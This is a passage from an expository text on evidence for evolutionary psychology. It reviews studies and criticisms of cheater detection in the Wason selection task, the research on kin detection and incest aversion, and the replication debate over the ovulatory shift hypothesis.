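R.M. is only one patient, though, and two others with overlapping damage showed no such gap. One scored 83% on contracts and 85% on precautions, and the other scored 100% on both. Cosmides and Tooby do not mention any patient with the opposite pattern, who could reason about contracts but not precautions. They argue that R.M.'s case is informative without such a patient because the two sets of problems were matched in difficulty.

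Even if two separate systems exist, brain damage cannot show whether selection or learning produced them, because learning can also give a skill its own place in the brain. A stroke can destroy the ability to read while leaving speech largely intact, even though reading did not evolve by natural selection.

### Relevance

Dan Sperber and Vittorio Girotto doubt that the selection task tests reasoning at all. In their view, people who read the problem immediately form an impression of which facts matter, and choose the cards that seem relevant. In 1995 Sperber, Francesco Cara and Girotto published a recipe for making almost any version easy:

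1. Choose P and Q so that cases of P without Q are easier to picture than cases of P with Q.
2. Tell a story in which it matters more whether there are any cases of P without Q.
3. State the rule in a way that sounds natural in the story.

They wrote a problem about a prince who boasts that his country has no serious economic problems because everyone of working age has a job. A person of working age without a job is easy to picture because there is a common word, "unemployed", and finding one would embarrass the prince. The problem involves no bargain or duty, yet 70% of people solved it. In a version where the prince said that everyone over 65 was without a job, only 25% solved it.

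Girotto and other colleagues later got most people to fail the task with a rule that stated a duty. The rule was that travellers to East Africa must be immunised against cholera. When people had to check whether travellers had obeyed the rule, 62% chose P and not-Q. When they learned that the rule was no longer in force, and had to check whether misinformed travellers had obeyed it anyway, only 15% chose those cards, and 71% chose P and Q, the cards for travellers who might have obeyed.

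These experiments refute the claim that only specialised mechanisms, such as one for detecting cheats, can produce a high success rate. The relevance account can also explain the effects of benefit and intent, because discovering a deliberate cheat has more consequences than discovering a mistake. But Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby predicted those effects from a theory about cheats, whereas the relevance account explains them only afterwards. To match that predictive success, its defenders would need to say beforehand how much each change in a story alters relevance.

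Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby replied in 2000 with a "principle of pre-emptive specificity", under which a specialised mental system should take control when it and a general one both respond to a problem. This could be true, but it makes the selection task less useful as a test, since one can credit success on problems about bargains to cheater detection and success on any others to relevance. R.M. is a harder case for the relevance account, because its defenders would have to explain why his sense of relevance failed for bargains but not for precautions.

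Sperber and Girotto object that researchers have relied almost entirely on a task that cannot reveal a mechanism for detecting cheats. They do not deny that such a mechanism may exist. Nor are they opposed to evolutionary psychology, since they think that people understand one another through an evolved, specialised mechanism.

### Tests in other places and at other ages

The basic finding has held up well. Cosmides and Tooby cite studies of adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Italy, France, Hong Kong and Japan, and of schoolchildren in Ecuador, in which people did much better with social contracts than with most other rules. Cosmides and Tooby are not neutral, but Sperber and Girotto also accept that other researchers have found similar results. Several laboratories have confirmed that people do worse with permission rules that involve no benefit. The evidence from brain damage,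 by contrast, depends largely on one patient, R.M.

Lawrence Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides gave the task to the Shiwiar, who live by hunting and gardening in a remote part of the Ecuadorian Amazon. The Shiwiar trade much less with strangers than people in market economies do. If people learned to detect cheats from frequent dealings with strangers, the Shiwiar should have done worse. They chose the cards that could reveal a cheat as often as Harvard students did. They also chose the other cards more often than the students did, but were still more than twice as likely to choose a given card when it could reveal a cheat as when it could not.

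Under the usual standard, people pass only if they choose the two correct cards and no others. The researchers instead compared choices card by card, which is reasonable because someone who also checks for generosity is still looking for cheats. But the study does not show that detecting cheats is independent of experience, since the Shiwiar also share food, return favours and presumably meet people who do not.

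Young children can recognise cheating too. Paul Harris and María Núñez told British children about a girl whose mother said she must wear an apron if she rode her bicycle, then asked which of four pictures showed her being naughty. For rules like this, 72% to 83% of three-year-olds chose correctly, but only 40% of three- and four-year-olds found the violation when the rule was a description rather than a requirement. In another study, four-year-olds called a deliberate violation naughty 81% of the time and an accidental one 10% of the time. Few three-year-olds can have had much practice at trade, but they have had a lot of practice at being told what they may do and at explaining that they broke a rule by accident.

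*Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* tested whether people detect cheaters without conscious effort. The psychologists compared people with different levels of general mental capacity, compared adolescents of two ages, and gave people a second task to do at the same time. Performance on a descriptive rule depended on available mental capacity, but performance on a social contract did not. We would expect this result from a specialised mechanism, but also from a well-practised skill such as reading, since fluent readers understand words without trying to.

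### Lloyd's objections

Lloyd denies that Cosmides's 1989 paper contained a crucial experiment that could rule out Cheng and Holyoak's theory. In her view, Cosmides reinterpreted every permission rule that people handled well, including Cheng and Holyoak's abstract rule about action A and precondition P, as a social contract. To do this, Cosmides had to count any requirement as a cost.

Lloyd gives the counterexample of a rule that people may donate blood if they are HIV-negative. Being HIV-negative is a precondition, but it is not something donors give anyone in return. She argues that the original reason for looking for cheats applies only where people must actually give something up, because otherwise nobody has a motive to cheat.

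Cosmides and Tooby don't mention Lloyd, but they answer the general point by saying that exchange depends on conditions, not costs. Suppose a man loses nothing by helping others, but helps only people who do something useful for him. He still needs to notice who fails to do it, because he could be spending his time with a better partner. Social contract theory therefore allows requirements that cost nothing.

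This answers the objection about costs, but it also brings social contract theory closer to the permission schema. A "requirement" now differs little from a "precondition", so the theories differ in the roles they give to benefit and intent. The experiments on benefit and intent count against the schema as Cheng and Holyoak first described it. Lloyd suggests that they could expand their theory to include costs and benefits. They could presumably add intentions too, but the expanded theory would only accommodate the existing results until someone derived a new prediction from it.

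Lloyd also asks why evolution should have favoured people who turn over only two cards, when they could learn more by turning over all four. The instructions discourage this because Wason designed the task to test logic, not to imitate ancestral life. The Shiwiar's interest in the other cards suggests that her objection has some merit. But it concerns how researchers score the task and does not explain why people prefer the cards that could reveal a cheat.

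Lloyd is less persuasive when she objects that social contract theory refers to perceived benefits, whereas selection depends on real ones. A mind can only act on what it perceives, so ancestors' perceptions need only have matched real benefits often enough for selection to favor the mechanism. They probably did for food and help in illness, though Lloyd is right that Cosmides and Tooby gave no evidence of this.

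### Evolved or learned?

Lloyd's most important objection concerns where the ability comes from. Cosmides acknowledged in 1989 that her experiments did not test this. According to Lloyd, she relied instead on the general claim that natural selection produces specialised mechanisms for important problems. But the research was supposed to show whether selection did so in this case.

Cosmides and Tooby have since argued that learning cannot explain the ability. All animals can learn from reward and punishment, but very few engage in exchange, so this kind of learning cannot be enough for it. They also point out that some monkeys and apes return favours, which shows that exchange does not require language. The argument excludes the simplest kinds of learning, but not a more powerful capacity for social learning in primates, which Lloyd considers a plausible alternative.

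Cosmides and Tooby have also stressed that people understand exchange without explicit instruction. Lloyd replies that young monkeys and apes also acquire complex social skills with little instruction, partly through experience. Children learn much in the same way, including who is likely to lose their temper.

The experiments therefore give good support to the fifth premise, that the predicted features exist. People look for those who have taken a benefit without meeting a requirement, and look harder when the violation would be deliberate. The fourth premise, that rival hypotheses do not predict these features, holds for formal logic, familiarity and the original permission schema, but not for the possibility that people learn about cheating from childhood experience with promises, rules and quarrels over turns.

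Lloyd proposed that researchers find out which experiences would teach people such a schema, then compare societies where those experiences are common with societies where they are rare. The Shiwiar study did this for trade with strangers. This would be much harder for exchange as a whole, because anthropologists have found exchange in every culture they have described.

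## Kin detection and incest aversion

Critics of the research on cheaters suggest that people may simply have learned about cheating as children. Evolutionary psychologists who study kin detection agree that childhood experience matters and try to predict which experiences lead someone to treat another child as a brother or sister. They expect the same experiences to affect how much people help a sibling and how strongly they dislike the idea of sex with one.

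Hamilton's rule implies that selection can favor helping close relatives, but having children with them is dangerous. Most people carry some harmful genes that do little damage unless a person inherits a copy from each parent. Suppose a mother carries one copy of such a gene. There is a 1/4 chance that her son and daughter both inherit it. If both do and they have a child together, that child has a 1/4 chance of getting two copies, so the overall chance is 1/16. If the daughter instead has a child with an unrelated man, and 1% of people carry the gene, the chance is 1/2 × 1/100 × 1/4 = 1/800.

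### Westermarck and the natural experiments

In 1891 Edward Westermarck, a Finnish philosopher and anthropologist, proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an innate aversion to sex with one another. He thought the aversion evolved because inbreeding harmed our ancestors' descendants. Because the aversion responds to living together rather than to kinship itself, it should also arise between unrelated children who share a home. Westermarck also believed that laws against incest grew out of the aversion.

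Sigmund Freud believed almost the opposite, that people's first sexual desires are for their own family and that disgust at incest conceals them. By 1920 few scholars still accepted Westermarck's view. It became popular again after the 1960s, when anthropologists began to study marriages between people who had grown up together without being siblings.

Arthur Wolf studied more than 14,000 marriages in northern Taiwan. In a "major" marriage, the couple first met on their wedding day. In a "minor" marriage, the husband's family had adopted the wife as a young girl and raised her with him. Wolf found that major marriages produced 25% more children and minor marriages were 2.5 times as likely to end in divorce (Shor and Simchai 2009, *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*). The younger the girl was when adopted, the fewer children the couple tended to have and the more often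 they divorced. Justine McCabe found something similar in a Lebanese village, where men often married a cousin they had grown up with. These couples had 23% fewer children than others and divorced four times as often.

The best-known case comes from Israel's kibbutzim, collective rural communities. Until about the 1980s, most kibbutz children lived from birth in a house with others their own age and saw their parents for only two to four hours each afternoon. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people who grew up this way. He found only 14 between members of the same peer group, or 0.5%, whereas he calculated that about 4% would be expected in small groups. None of those 14 couples had spent all of their first six years together. Shepher's 1971 abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance*, reports no marriages within a peer group, perhaps because it left out those couples.

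All of these figures have other possible explanations. John Hartung re-analysed the kibbutz data in 1985 and concluded that the number of marriages within peer groups was close to what chance would produce, given how many other partners were available. In Taiwan, families often treated adopted girls harshly, and neighbours looked down on minor marriages. The anthropologist Dwight Read adds that the couple grew up as brother and sister and learned otherwise only shortly before they had to marry, so the ordinary incest taboo might explain their reluctance. Couples in the minor and cousin marriages still averaged more than four children, so growing up together seems at most to have dulled their attraction.

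### What the task analysis added

Westermarck linked one childhood experience, living together, to one adult feeling, sexual aversion. In their 1987 task analysis, Cosmides and Tooby already said that people would need cues to kinship, which would make them more willing to help relatives and less willing to have sex with them. They also explained why people could not learn to avoid incest by trial and error. A woman who lost a baby after sex with her brother could not tell that incest was the cause, because many other things would have happened to her around the same time.

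Twenty years later, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed a more specific mechanism. They think the mind keeps a separate estimate of relatedness, which they call a kinship index, for each familiar person. A high index makes people more willing to help that person and more averse to sex with them. The mind calculates the index from two cues:

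- **Maternal care of a newborn.** Among our ancestors, a baby that one's own mother nursed and carried was almost certainly a sibling.
- **Years of living together.** Parents kept their children near them until late adolescence, so siblings spent more of their childhood together than other children did.

The first cue is more reliable, but only older siblings can use it. If Anna is five when Ben is born, she sees their mother caring for him as a baby. Ben never saw anyone care for Anna as a baby, so he has to rely on how long they live together. This led to three predictions:

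1. Without the maternal cue, more years together should mean more help, more disgust at the thought of sex with the sibling, and stronger moral opposition to incest between other siblings.
2. The maternal cue should have the same three effects.
3. With the maternal cue, the number of years together should matter much less, or not at all.

Lieberman and colleagues also argue that the cues must be built in, because a child would already have to know who its relatives are to learn which cues indicate kinship. But parents can tell a child who its relatives are, and people everywhere have words for relatives. The argument works for an animal without language, but for humans it shows only that they need some cue they don't have to work out for themselves.

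### The 2007 study

Over 600 people took part, mostly in their late teens and early twenties. For each sibling, they reported how long they had lived together, at what ages, and whether they were sure of having the same biological parents. Different groups then completed four measures:

- **Help:** how many favours they had done for the sibling in the past month, plus their willingness to donate a kidney, from 0 to 6.
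- **Moral opposition:** how they ranked sex and marriage between a brother and sister among 19 wrongs, which included robbing a bank and smoking marijuana.
- **Disgust rating:** how disgusting they would find kissing and having sex with the sibling, from 0 to 6 for each. The researchers used only the men's answers, because nearly all the women gave the highest scores.
- **Disgust ranking:** how disgusting they would find sexual contact with the sibling, on a scale from 1 to 50, compared with seven other acts.

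The table gives the correlation between each measure and years of living together, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Maternal cue absent | Maternal cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust rating (men) | 0.24 | −0.18 |
| Disgust ranking | 0.33 | −0.10 |

As the researchers predicted, years of living together mattered only for people who lacked the maternal cue. This interaction was statistically significant for three of the measures but not for moral opposition, which had data from only 74 people. People without the maternal cue took roughly 14 to 18 years of living together to reach the levels found in those who had it.

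Lieberman and colleagues infer from this that the mind combines the cues before using them. One cue cancelled the other's effect, in much the same way for help and disgust, whereas the two effects should have added together if each cue acted directly on help and disgust. A single kinship index would explain this neatly, but two separate systems could also follow the same rule, since each would work better by relying on the more reliable cue.

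### How strong is the evidence for each cue?

The researchers ruled out some simple alternative explanations for the effects of years lived together. Moral opposition to incest was related only to years lived with a sibling of the opposite sex. If long shared childhoods were just a sign of stable or religious families, years with a brother should have affected a man's view of incest as much as years with a sister. People who had lived with a sibling for longer also did not consider themselves more generous in general.

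The evidence for the maternal cue is more mixed. The data link it fairly clearly to more help, but only weakly to more sexual aversion. Among older siblings, the cue still predicted help after the researchers controlled for years together, while years together no longer predicted help after they controlled for the cue. The same comparison for moral opposition involved only 30 older siblings. The reported numbers imply that 27 of them had the cue, so the result depends on about three people who did not. On the disgust ranking, people with the cue averaged 46.9 and those without it 46.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

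The researchers also inferred whether people had seen their mother caring for the baby, instead of asking them. They counted this cue as present if a person had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain that they had the same mother. Pairs with the cue were therefore at least half-siblings, while pairs without it included step-siblings and adopted siblings. Among pairs without the cue, years together were closely related to whether the two were full siblings, half-siblings or not blood relatives. People might simply help the siblings they know to be close kin, in which case years together would predict help only where kinship varied.

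Lieberman and colleagues tested this using people's beliefs about how they were related to older siblings. When the researchers controlled for each factor while testing the other, years together predicted the three measures of sexual aversion, but beliefs did not. For help, beliefs had a clear effect of their own (a correlation of 0.29), while the effect of years together shrank to 0.12 and was no longer statistically significant. The paper's claim that years together predict the outcomes better than beliefs do is therefore true of sexual aversion but not of help. But beliefs were usually correct, so their effect on help may reflect some other cue to actual relatedness, such as resemblance.

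People with older step-siblings or adopted siblings provide a more direct test, because they know these siblings are not blood relatives. The longer they had lived with a sibling, the more they helped that sibling (correlation 0.38) and, among men, the more the idea of sex with that sibling disgusted them (0.47). We would expect this if the mechanism ignores explicit knowledge of kinship, but the correlations come from just 22 and 16 sibling pairs.

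### What people from kibbutzim remember

Marriage records don't measure attraction, so Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 people from 22 kibbutzim who had lived with their peer group for at least their first six years. A third remembered being strongly attracted to at least one peer of the opposite sex, and another 20% remembered moderate attraction. Most of the rest said they had been indifferent. Only two people, both women, described anything like aversion. Yet only three of the 60 had consensual sexual intercourse with someone from their group.

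People most often explained this restraint by saying they did not want to damage the group. Shor and Simchai conclude that people avoid sex in any small, close group they cannot easily leave, because a failed romance would hurt everyone in it. They also dispute Shepher's claim that kibbutz parents favoured marriages within the peer group. Earlier observers had reported that teachers and parents disapproved of sex between peers, and one interviewee remembered people asking whether her relationship with a classmate was incest.

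These interviews are good evidence against a strong version of Westermarck's hypothesis, in which growing up together reliably produces disgust, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it reduces attraction. The researchers counted people as attracted if they had desired even one peer, and the average group had about six of the opposite sex. They did not systematically compare this with attraction to people outside the group, although some interviewees said they found outsiders more attractive. They also found interviewees through personal contacts and asked some of them about feelings from fifty years earlier.

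Alexandra Maryanski and two colleagues objected that many of the younger interviewees had spent much more time with their families than earlier kibbutz children had. Shor and Simchai defended their findings in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim* (2012). They pointed out that all their interviewees had slept, eaten and washed with their peers until at least the age of six, and that Westermarck's hypothesis doesn't mention time with parents.

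Lieberman and Thalma Lobel returned to the kibbutz in 2012 with anonymous questionnaires, which 49 people completed. They asked about each peer of the opposite sex separately, so they could relate attraction to years spent together. Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, reports that men were less attracted to the women they had lived with for longer, as Lieberman and Lobel expected, but women were more attracted to the men they had lived with for longer. On a scale from −10 for strong aversion to 10 for strong attraction, the men's averages in the two samples were −2.05 and −1.39. Individual scores varied widely, and if they followed a bell curve, more than a third of the men would have had positive scores.

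Shor thinks the two studies are easier to reconcile than they seem. Lieberman and Lobel averaged people's current feelings about all their peers, while he and Simchai looked for any attraction at any time, especially in adolescence. A man who had once desired one girl in his group but was indifferent to the others could fit both sets of results.

Shor also points to a finding that Westermarck's hypothesis does not easily explain. Lieberman and Lobel's participants rated the wrongness of certain acts from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong). Sex between a brother and sister averaged 3.76 and sex between kibbutz classmates 8.86, even though kibbutz children spent far more time with classmates than with siblings. Shor concludes that the incest taboo had a stronger effect than growing up together. The maternal cue could explain part of the difference, since kibbutz mothers did breastfeed and older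 children visited them each day, but it could not explain how younger siblings felt about older ones. The ratings also weaken Shor's view that kibbutz norms strongly discouraged sex between peers, because adults who had grown up under those norms saw almost nothing wrong with it.

### Tests in other countries

Six later studies in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina tested the two cues. Both the maternal cue and years of living together again predicted help between siblings. Seeing one's father care for a newborn had no effect. This makes sense if paternity was less certain than maternity among our ancestors, but a father's care would still have been some evidence of kinship, so an effect would probably have fit the model too.

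*Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* studied families that combine children from different relationships and found that living together influenced sibling relationships more than genetic relatedness did. These families are a useful test because the children who live together are often not the ones who are most closely related. The result fits the idea that people respond to a cue of kinship rather than to kinship itself, though most people would expect children who live together to grow closer anyway.

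Results for sexual aversion have been less consistent. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found that the time women had lived with a sister affected their disgust and moral judgement of incest, but time with a brother did not show this pattern. The 2007 study had found the opposite, that only years with a sibling of the other sex mattered. The researchers suggest that women may empathise more with a sister, or may react more strongly because a sister risks more than a brother if incest leads to a child. They proposed these explanations after seeing the result. Their sample was small, so the failure to replicate the 2007 finding is not decisive. But if the cue works by reducing a woman's own risk of incest, years with a sister should not matter more than years with a brother.

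Researchers also disagree about whether there is a sensitive period in early childhood. In the 2007 study, total years together generally predicted help and aversion better than the age at which siblings began living together. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* (Luo, 2011) found that men who lacked the maternal cue felt a stronger aversion to sibling incest if they and their sister were less than about three years apart in age. Wolf likewise found the largest effects among girls adopted before age three. These possibilities are hard to separate because children who start living together earlier usually also live together longer. *Beyond Westermarck* considers a third possibility, that people respond to having the same mother figure or to another child's resemblance to their mother. Both of these ideas also fit the data from Taiwan and the kibbutzim.

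### Taboo and family role

The social taboo against incest probably accounts for much of the general disgust at sex between siblings, and childhood experience for some of the differences between people. In the 2007 study, men rated sex with a sister 11.1 out of 12 for disgust on average. Years of living together can't be the main reason for such a high average, since many of these men had lived with their sisters for only part of their childhood. But the taboo applies to all siblings, so by itself it does not explain why aversion increased with the number of years together. Wolf now favours a theory that combines the two explanations, set out in *Incest Avoidance and the Incest Taboos*.

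Other evolutionary predictions about incest are harder to distinguish from the effects of a learned taboo. Antfolk, Lieberman and Santtila (2012), in *Fitness Costs Predict Inbreeding Aversion Irrespective of Self-Involvement*, reasoned that incest also harms the fitness of the rest of the family, so people should object more strongly the more closely they are related to those involved. In a similar study, *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs*, people chose which of two incestuous situations they would rather avoid, and their choices closely followed the predicted costs. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether cultural norms produced these choices. Most societies condemn sex with a sibling more than sex with a cousin, so someone who had only learned the local rules would often give the same answers.

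Family role is a more serious rival explanation. Parents teach children to share with a brother or sister and not to think of them as a possible partner. A step-sibling who arrives late may never fully acquire this role, while one who stays for ten years probably will. This explains why years together increase both help and sexual aversion. It can also explain the interaction between the cues, because the family regards a newborn as a sibling from the first day, so further years add nothing.

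Some evidence counts against this explanation. If only family role mattered, living with a baby from birth should be enough to make an older child treat it as a sibling, whoever its mother was. In the 2007 study, neither living together from birth nor having the same mother predicted help on its own once the researchers controlled for the combination of the two. A father's care also had no effect, although a father who looks after a baby marks it as part of the family too. But only 26 of the 128 pairs in the first comparison lacked the maternal cue, so very few can have lived together from birth with different mothers.

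### Which findings were novel?

The link between years of living together and sexual aversion was not temporally novel. Westermarck had proposed it in 1891, and *Does morality have a biological basis?* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2003) had already found that people who lived longer with an opposite-sex sibling were more opposed to incest. The researchers knew this when they built their model, so the link was not use-novel either.

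The idea that the same years of living together should also increase help was newer, and two rival explanations do not predict both more help and less sexual attraction. If people simply grow fond of those they know well, they should help them more, but they have no reason to find them less attractive. A taboo on incest does not predict willingness to donate a kidney. An explanation based on family role, however, does predict both effects.

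The most novel prediction was that years of living together would have no effect when the maternal cue was present. Studies of kibbutzim and minor marriages could not have suggested this, because the children in them were not siblings, and explanations based on fondness or taboo give no reason to expect it. The researchers derived it by asking what information older and younger siblings would each have had in the past, so it is a good example of forward inference. However, without a preregistered plan, readers have only the researchers' word that they made the prediction before they saw the data.

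Two unusual kinds of family could help distinguish the maternal-cue hypothesis from its remaining rivals. In one, a child's mother adopts an unrelated newborn and cares for it in front of the child. In the other, a child lives with its father and stepmother when they have a baby, who is the child's genetic half-sibling. The maternal-cue hypothesis predicts that children will later help the adopted sibling more than children in the second family help the half-sibling. If people go by known kinship, the half-sibling should get more help. If they go by family role, there is no clear reason to expect a difference. The 2007 study could not make this comparison because it counted the maternal cue as absent in both cases.

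## The ovulatory shift hypothesis

According to the ovulatory shift hypothesis, women find certain kinds of men more attractive on the few days of the menstrual cycle when they can conceive. This prediction was as novel as the prediction that years of living together stop mattering when a child sees its mother care for a newborn, which has survived so far. The ovulatory shift hypothesis at first seemed more successful, because dozens of studies from 1998 onwards appeared to confirm it, but larger and more careful studies have mostly failed to find the effect.

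### Good genes, care and timing

Gildersleeve (2014), in *Meta-analytic and Experimental Investigations of Shifts in Women's Mate Preferences and Attractiveness*, explains the reasoning behind the hypothesis. In its best-known version, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Ancestral men differed in genetic quality, meaning how far their genes would help a child to survive and reproduce. They also differed in how well they cared for a partner and children.
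2. Women could detect signs of genetic quality, such as a symmetrical body or a masculine face.
3. Few women could find a long-term partner who offered both good genes and good care. Men with good genes attracted many women, so they had less reason to stay with one.
4. A woman with a caring partner could still get good genes for her child through an affair, but she risked losing her partner's help if he found out.
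5. Women can conceive only on about six days of each cycle, the day of ovulation and the five days before it.
6. Selection therefore favoured women who were more attracted to signs of good genes on those days than on others.

In the fifth step, timing matters because an affair on a random day of a 28-day cycle has a 6/28, or 21%, chance of falling on a fertile day. A woman who had affairs only on fertile days would have nearly five times as many chances to conceive for the same risk of discovery.

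Gildersleeve derives three predictions. On fertile days, women should be more attracted to signs of good genes when they judge men as sexual partners. This increase should be weak or absent when they judge men as long-term partners, because that choice has little effect on whom they have sex with that week. Attraction to signs of a good long-term partner, such as kindness, should not increase on fertile days, because a caring partner is useful whenever the relationship begins.

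The second step needs the most support. Infections and harmful mutations can make the two sides of a body grow slightly differently, so symmetry might indicate genes that resist such disturbances. Masculinity might indicate good genes because testosterone, which produces masculine features, may also weaken the immune system. Only men with good genes could then withstand the testosterone needed for a very masculine face. But Wood, Kressel and colleagues (2014), in *Meta-Analysis of Menstrual Cycle Effects on Women's Mate Preferences*, point out that this idea is compatible with opposite findings. High testosterone might go with better health, because only robust men can tolerate it, or with worse health, because it does harm.

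### Early support

For *Menstrual cycle variation in women's preferences for the scent of symmetrical men* (1998), Steven Gangestad and Randy Thornhill asked college women to rate how attractive they found the scent of shirts that men had worn. They had also measured how closely the left and right sides of each man's body matched. Women near peak fertility preferred the scent of more symmetrical men while other women showed no such preference, a result few people would have expected without the hypothesis.

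In 1999 Ian Penton-Voak and his colleagues reported a similar shift for faces they had made more masculine or feminine by computer. Women liked masculine faces more around ovulation than at other times. According to *Ovulation, sex hormones, and women's mating psychology* (Jones, Hahn and DeBruine, 2018), the shift seemed largest when women who already had partners judged men for a short-term relationship. The theory about affairs predicts the largest shift in this case.

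In *Women's Preferences for Male Behavioral Displays Change Across the Menstrual Cycle*, Gangestad and other colleagues then showed 237 women videos of men competing for a lunch date. Women on fertile days were more attracted to men with a confident, competitive manner, but only as short-term partners.

By 2008, Gangestad and Thornhill had counted 16 statistically significant results out of 18, which is suspiciously many given how small the studies were. Jones and colleagues say that a study that tests the same women at different times needs 55 to 71 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, even with ovulation confirmed. A study that compares different women needs 900 to 1,000. Among the studies that tested the same women repeatedly and reported a significant shift in preferences for masculine faces, the median sample was 34.

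If the shift was real and each of the 18 tests had a 50% chance of detecting it, the chance of 16 or more successes would be about 1 in 1,500. So many successes would be likely only if the effect was large, if failures went unpublished, or if researchers had some freedom to turn failures into successes.

### Two meta-analyses, two verdicts

In 2014 two teams published meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies. Gildersleeve, Martie Haselton and Melissa Fales concluded that the shift was robust, in a meta-analysis that is also a chapter of Gildersleeve's dissertation. Wood and colleagues concluded that the few significant effects were probably artefacts of how researchers had done the studies.

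The table gives the average shift in standard deviations, a measure of how much women's ratings vary. A positive number means fertile women had the stronger preference.

| Preference | Short-term partner | No relationship specified | Long-term partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signs of good genes (Gildersleeve) | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Masculinity (Wood and colleagues) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Dominance (Wood and colleagues) | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
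| Symmetry (Wood and colleagues) | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

Gildersleeve's first two figures are statistically significant, and the pattern matches the predictions. She also found no shift in preferences for signs of a good long-term partner. Of Wood and colleagues' figures, only the 0.32 for symmetry is significant.

The two teams' estimates differ less than their conclusions do. Wood and colleagues' estimate for masculinity in short-term partners ranges from −0.07 to 0.24 within its margin of error, which includes Gildersleeve and colleagues' estimate of 0.21. The teams also used largely the same evidence, with 31 published articles in common, and differed mainly in how they grouped and interpreted it.

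Gildersleeve combined all the supposed signs of good genes, which made a small effect easier to detect. Wood and colleagues analysed each sign separately, sometimes with only five or six studies, so they could easily have missed a small effect. But if symmetry and masculinity both indicate good genes, the shift should appear for each, and Gildersleeve's results for individual signs were uneven. She found no shift in preference for masculine faces in short-term partners (−0.02), even though this shift was one of the field's best-known claims. The shift in preference for the scent of symmetrical men was very large (0.83), but it came from three studies with 141 women in total and was not statistically significant.

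The teams also disagreed about studies that asked women only how attractive a man was. Gildersleeve and colleagues expected these ratings to resemble ratings of short-term partners, because women care more about looks in a short-term partner. Wood and colleagues thought the hypothesis predicted a shift only for short-term partners. A shift in the general ratings therefore supported the hypothesis in one analysis and contradicted it in the other. A more exact hypothesis would have settled this before anyone collected the data.

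Unpublished studies were another source of disagreement. Wood and colleagues found an average shift towards masculine men of 0.11 in published studies and −0.03 in unpublished ones. Gildersleeve also found larger effects in published studies but, after other checks, she was not convinced that selective publication explained the overall result.

### How a flexible window produces false positives

Wendy Wood and Lucas Carden note in *Elusiveness of Menstrual Cycle Effects on Mate Preferences* (2014) that researchers had defined the fertile part of the cycle as anything from 3 to 15 days, although the true window is about 6. Most had estimated its timing from women's reports of when their last period began.

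This freedom matters because researchers usually call a result significant if it would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Someone who tries five independent tests of an effect that does not exist has a

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

chance of at least one significant result. Tests of five different windows on the same women are not independent, because the windows overlap, so the chance would be somewhere between 5% and 23%. But researchers had other choices too. Five windows, two rules for excluding participants and three kinds of relationship would allow 30 different analyses. Harris, Pashler and Mickes (2014), in *Elastic Analysis Procedures*, called the problem "incurable (but preventable)". Preregistration can prevent it in new studies, but nobody can now tell how many analyses the authors of an old one tried.

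In 1994 Peter Frost reported that women in the first 20 days of their cycle had a stronger preference for darker-skinned men than women later in the cycle did. When Wood and colleagues reanalyzed his data, the difference was no longer significant if they ended the first group at day 19 instead of day 20. It also disappeared when they compared the six most fertile days with the rest.

Wood and colleagues found larger shifts in preferences for both masculinity and symmetry in studies that used wider fertile windows. A real shift should be harder to detect in those studies, because a window that is too wide includes many women who are not fertile. Wood and colleagues found no shift in the 24 results from studies that had checked women's position in the cycle, for example with hormone tests. The shifts also shrank over the years and were close to zero in the most recent studies.

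Gangestad replied that a wider window can be more accurate because women ovulate on different days, so a nine-day window catches some fertile women whom a six-day window misses. Wood (2016), in *Reply to Gangestad's (2016) Comment on Wood, Kressel, Joshi, and Louie (2014)*, answered with data from women with confirmed ovulation. On day 7 of the cycle, 18% of these women were in their fertile window, slightly less than the 21% expected on a random day. Adding day 7 to the window therefore makes the fertile group less distinct from the other women.

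Gildersleeve and her colleagues defended the shift with a test called a p-curve. If researchers try different analyses until one is significant, many of their p-values should fall just below the 5% threshold. If an effect is real, more should fall far below it, which is what Gildersleeve's team found. Wood objects that the test used few studies, as few as 14 in one case, and depended on very large effects from Gangestad's group. She accepts that those effects were too large to be the result of adjusting analyses just to reach the threshold. But she also reports that Gangestad and Thornhill excluded 46% of participants from their 1998 scent study, which shows that they had other important choices to make.

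This doesn't prove that anyone searched for a favourable window. Wood herself says that the link between wide windows and large effects could have several explanations. The remedy was to test many women, confirm when they ovulated and decide on the analysis beforehand.

### Studies that measured hormones

Several groups did most or all of this. Jones and colleagues list the main results on whether individual women's preferences for masculine or, in some cases, symmetrical men changed over time:

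| What women judged | Number of women | Tests | Change with fertility | Change with hormones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 115 | Daily for one cycle | No | Not tested |
| Faces and bodies | 110 | Daily for one cycle | No | Not tested |
| Faces and bodies | 105 | Daily for one cycle | Not tested | No |
| Faces | 68 | Twice | No | Yes, among 36 women |
| Faces | 351 | Weekly for one to three cycles | Not tested | No |
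| Bodies | 157 | Weekly for two cycles | No | No |
| Voices | 195 | Twice | No | No |
| Voices | 112 | Weekly for one cycle | No | No |

Benedict Jones and his colleagues ran the study with 351 women. *Time perception of attractive male faces and voices* (2025) gives the study's sample as 584 and calls it the largest to follow women's hormones and their preferences for masculine faces over time. The smaller number presumably excludes women on the contraceptive pill, whom the study also tested. The study's weakness is that it did not confirm ovulation, but it measured hormones in saliva, which should have predicted preferences if hormones cause the shift.

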